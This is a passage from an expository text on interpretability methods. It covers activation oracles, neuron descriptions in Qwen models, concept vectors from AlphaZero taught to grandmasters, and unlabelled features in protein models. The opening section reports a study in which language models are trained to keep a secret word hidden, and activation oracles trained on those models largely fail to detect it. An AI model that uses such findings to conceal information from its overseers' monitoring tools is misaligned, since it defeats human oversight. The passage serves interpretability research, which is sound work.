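Oracles can also miss information that the activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then asked three kinds of oracle to name the word from these models' activations. An oracle trained on the original model named it 94 per cent of the time, oracles trained on a model with a different secret word 71 per cent, and oracles trained on a model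 with the same secret word 35 per cent.

Training the oracle on the right model made it perform worse, probably because the secret word left a trace in every activation it saw during training. Since this constant signal didn't help it answer questions that varied, the oracle may have learned to ignore it. Probes could still read the word inside the oracle, although Bersia and Gaintseva caution that similar probes on the original activations may have detected the particular model rather than the concept. Training on the right model did much less harm for models trained to refuse all hints, which were harder for every oracle to read.

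In the invented example, an oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the component doesn't represent it. The team can check for concepts the oracle misses by asking it about directions whose meaning they already know.

### Individual neurons as a vocabulary

An older approach describes individual neurons instead of learned directions. Researchers had largely given up on this for language models because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's 2023 *Decomposing language models into understandable components* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 learned features and used blinded human ratings as evidence that the features were easier to interpret than the neurons.

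In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

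Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy because a description such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from random text very well, even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. In a harder test, the judge simulated a neuron's activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

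Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, calls the work a solid contribution but points out that its figure of 90 per cent of neurons is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent in a 2023 study. He also quotes a remark that interpretability researchers were less impressed than people outside the field. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite view, that neurons commonly respond to several distinct concepts and that single-pass descriptions miss some of them.

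If neurons are readable, they could help to name the component. Each neuron j in an earlier MLP layer adds its activation a_j times a fixed vector w_j to the residual stream, where the team found the component. The neurons therefore contribute

Σⱼ aⱼ(u · wⱼ)

to the component's score, and the rest comes from the attention layers and the token embedding. The team can rank the neurons by how much their contributions differ between high and low scorers with the same label, then read the descriptions of those at the top.

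This works best when a few neurons dominate. The evidence for readable neurons mostly concerns strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. But thousands of weak contributions may add up to a large part of any statement's score on the component. The team can recompute the scores using only the strong activations to see how much remains. The Goodfire results don't imply that an arbitrary direction is readable. A network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special role that a principal component of the residual stream doesn't have.

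### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues extracted unnamed vectors from AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself, and tried to teach some of the world's best players what the vectors meant.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference. If z_t⁺ is the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line and z_t⁻ the activation at the same point in a rejected one, they looked for a vector v that solves

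minimise Σᵢ |vᵢ| subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T

Minimising the sum of absolute values favours a vector with few nonzero entries, which therefore involves few of the network's units. In practice the inequalities need a margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy them. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones, at different depths, narrows the range of possible vectors.

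Schut and colleagues wanted to favour advanced ideas, so they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They also checked the method on concepts with known labels. The inequalities held for 99 per cent of new comparisons at the layer the team used most when the concept was which pieces are on the board, and for 76 per cent when the concepts came from the chess program Stockfish.

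The researchers then tested whether the concept each vector represented could be taught, which removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's example positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts whose results they show, the student learned much more from the concept's own examples than from random positions.

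A further filter looked for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number in games between people, and computed a set of basis vectors for each. The novelty of v is

min_β |v − Σᵢ βᵢuᵢ^human|² − min_γ |v − Σᵢ γᵢuᵢ^machine|²

where both sums use the same number of basis vectors, k. A positive value means that the machine's games reconstruct v better. They kept a vector only if this held for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

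This filter measures which positions arise in play, and that is not quite the same as what people know. A vector found in positions typical of AlphaZero will tend to fit other AlphaZero positions better than positions from human games, even if a grandmaster who reached such a position would understand it at once. The supporting evidence is also modest. At the layer in question, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for human games.

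### Four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the human study. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores do not identify the players.

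| Player | Puzzles per stage | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, solving 13 of 52 puzzles in total before and 24 of 52 after. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a difference this large about 4 per cent of the time. Without the player who started at zero, the totals are 13 of 40 and 19 of 40, and chance would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

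The study also had no grandmasters practise on random AlphaZero positions, the control the researchers had used for the student network. The improvement could therefore come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style or to the test format. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. They also report that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in the last stage but chose another, which would lower the measured improvement.

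The players' comments give some idea of what the concepts mean. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king enough to justify giving up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster given this puzzle had chosen the natural developing move, and later called AlphaZero's choice clever. That player went from solving none of four puzzles on the concept to solving two of four. Another player did not learn a concept about playing for space while behind in material, and missed AlphaZero's move in the last stage after finding it in the first.

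Schut and colleagues also linked the new vectors to named chess concepts. The bishop concept had its strongest links to space and recapturing material. They suggest that AlphaZero often applies familiar ideas in different situations than people do, and ranks them differently. If so, some of these vectors may be new combinations of named concepts.

Each vector came from a contrast between moves that AlphaZero preferred and moves it rejected, so it was linked to behaviour from the start. The invented example uses a principal component, and PCA doesn't guarantee such a link, which limits what the study shows about that case. The researchers also discarded about 98 of every 100 vectors, while the team in the invented example has one component and wants to know what it means. The study gives some evidence that people can learn an unnamed vector from examples, but not that they could learn something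 from most unnamed directions.

### Unnamed features in protein models

In biology, researchers can also check features against databases that list many of the properties a model might have learned. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. Many of the learned features matched known annotations, such as binding sites. Others responded to consistent patterns but matched no annotation, and a language model wrote descriptions for some of them. The paper also used features to suggest annotations missing from individual proteins.

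A missing annotation is a known concept that nobody recorded for a particular protein, so another database can confirm it. A feature that matches no annotation in any protein is closer to the team's problem, and a database can't settle what it means. Good predictions on new sequences would show that the description fits the feature. Showing that the pattern matters to the protein would take a laboratory experiment, such as changing the relevant part of the sequence and measuring what the protein does. The evidence in *InterPLM* came from computation and existing records.

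### When no short description works

A direction may have no short description because it mixes several properties, as when truth and length have equal variance. Or it may have a short description that nobody has found. Cammarata reports that a neuron in an image model seemed to respond to both cats and cars, and now describes it as detecting V-shapes. A neuron in a language model fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on Bengali text, and turned out to respond to "pr" words in all three.

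Such cases are a reason to keep looking, but an ingenious person can find a common theme in almost any set of examples. "V-shape" counts as a discovery only if it predicts which new pictures activate the neuron, and does so better than equally inventive descriptions of random directions.

The team can measure how hard the component is to describe by allowing longer descriptions. For example, one clause might explain 10 per cent of the within-label variance on new statements, three clauses 25 per cent, and ten clauses 40 per cent. If random directions need just as many clauses to reach the same levels, there is no special reason to think the component is one concept. If three clauses describe the component as well as ten describe a random direction, it is probably a fairly simple property that lacks a convenient word.

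Schut and colleagues note that communicating what only a machine knows may require new language, but they used puzzles instead. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding until the word has the intended effect in a prompt. Their example words control the length and variety of the model's responses. People already had both concepts, so the experiments show that a model can learn a new word from people. It is harder for people to learn one from a model, because they can't acquire its meaning by adjusting an embedding.

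The team could teach the component by example instead. One group of people would study 40 statements with the same label, sorted by whether they score high or low on the component, and then sort new ones. A control group would do the same with statements sorted by a random direction. If the first group did clearly better and its members agreed with one another, they would share a concept even if none of them could define it. A new word for the component would then have a meaning that other people could learn in the same way.
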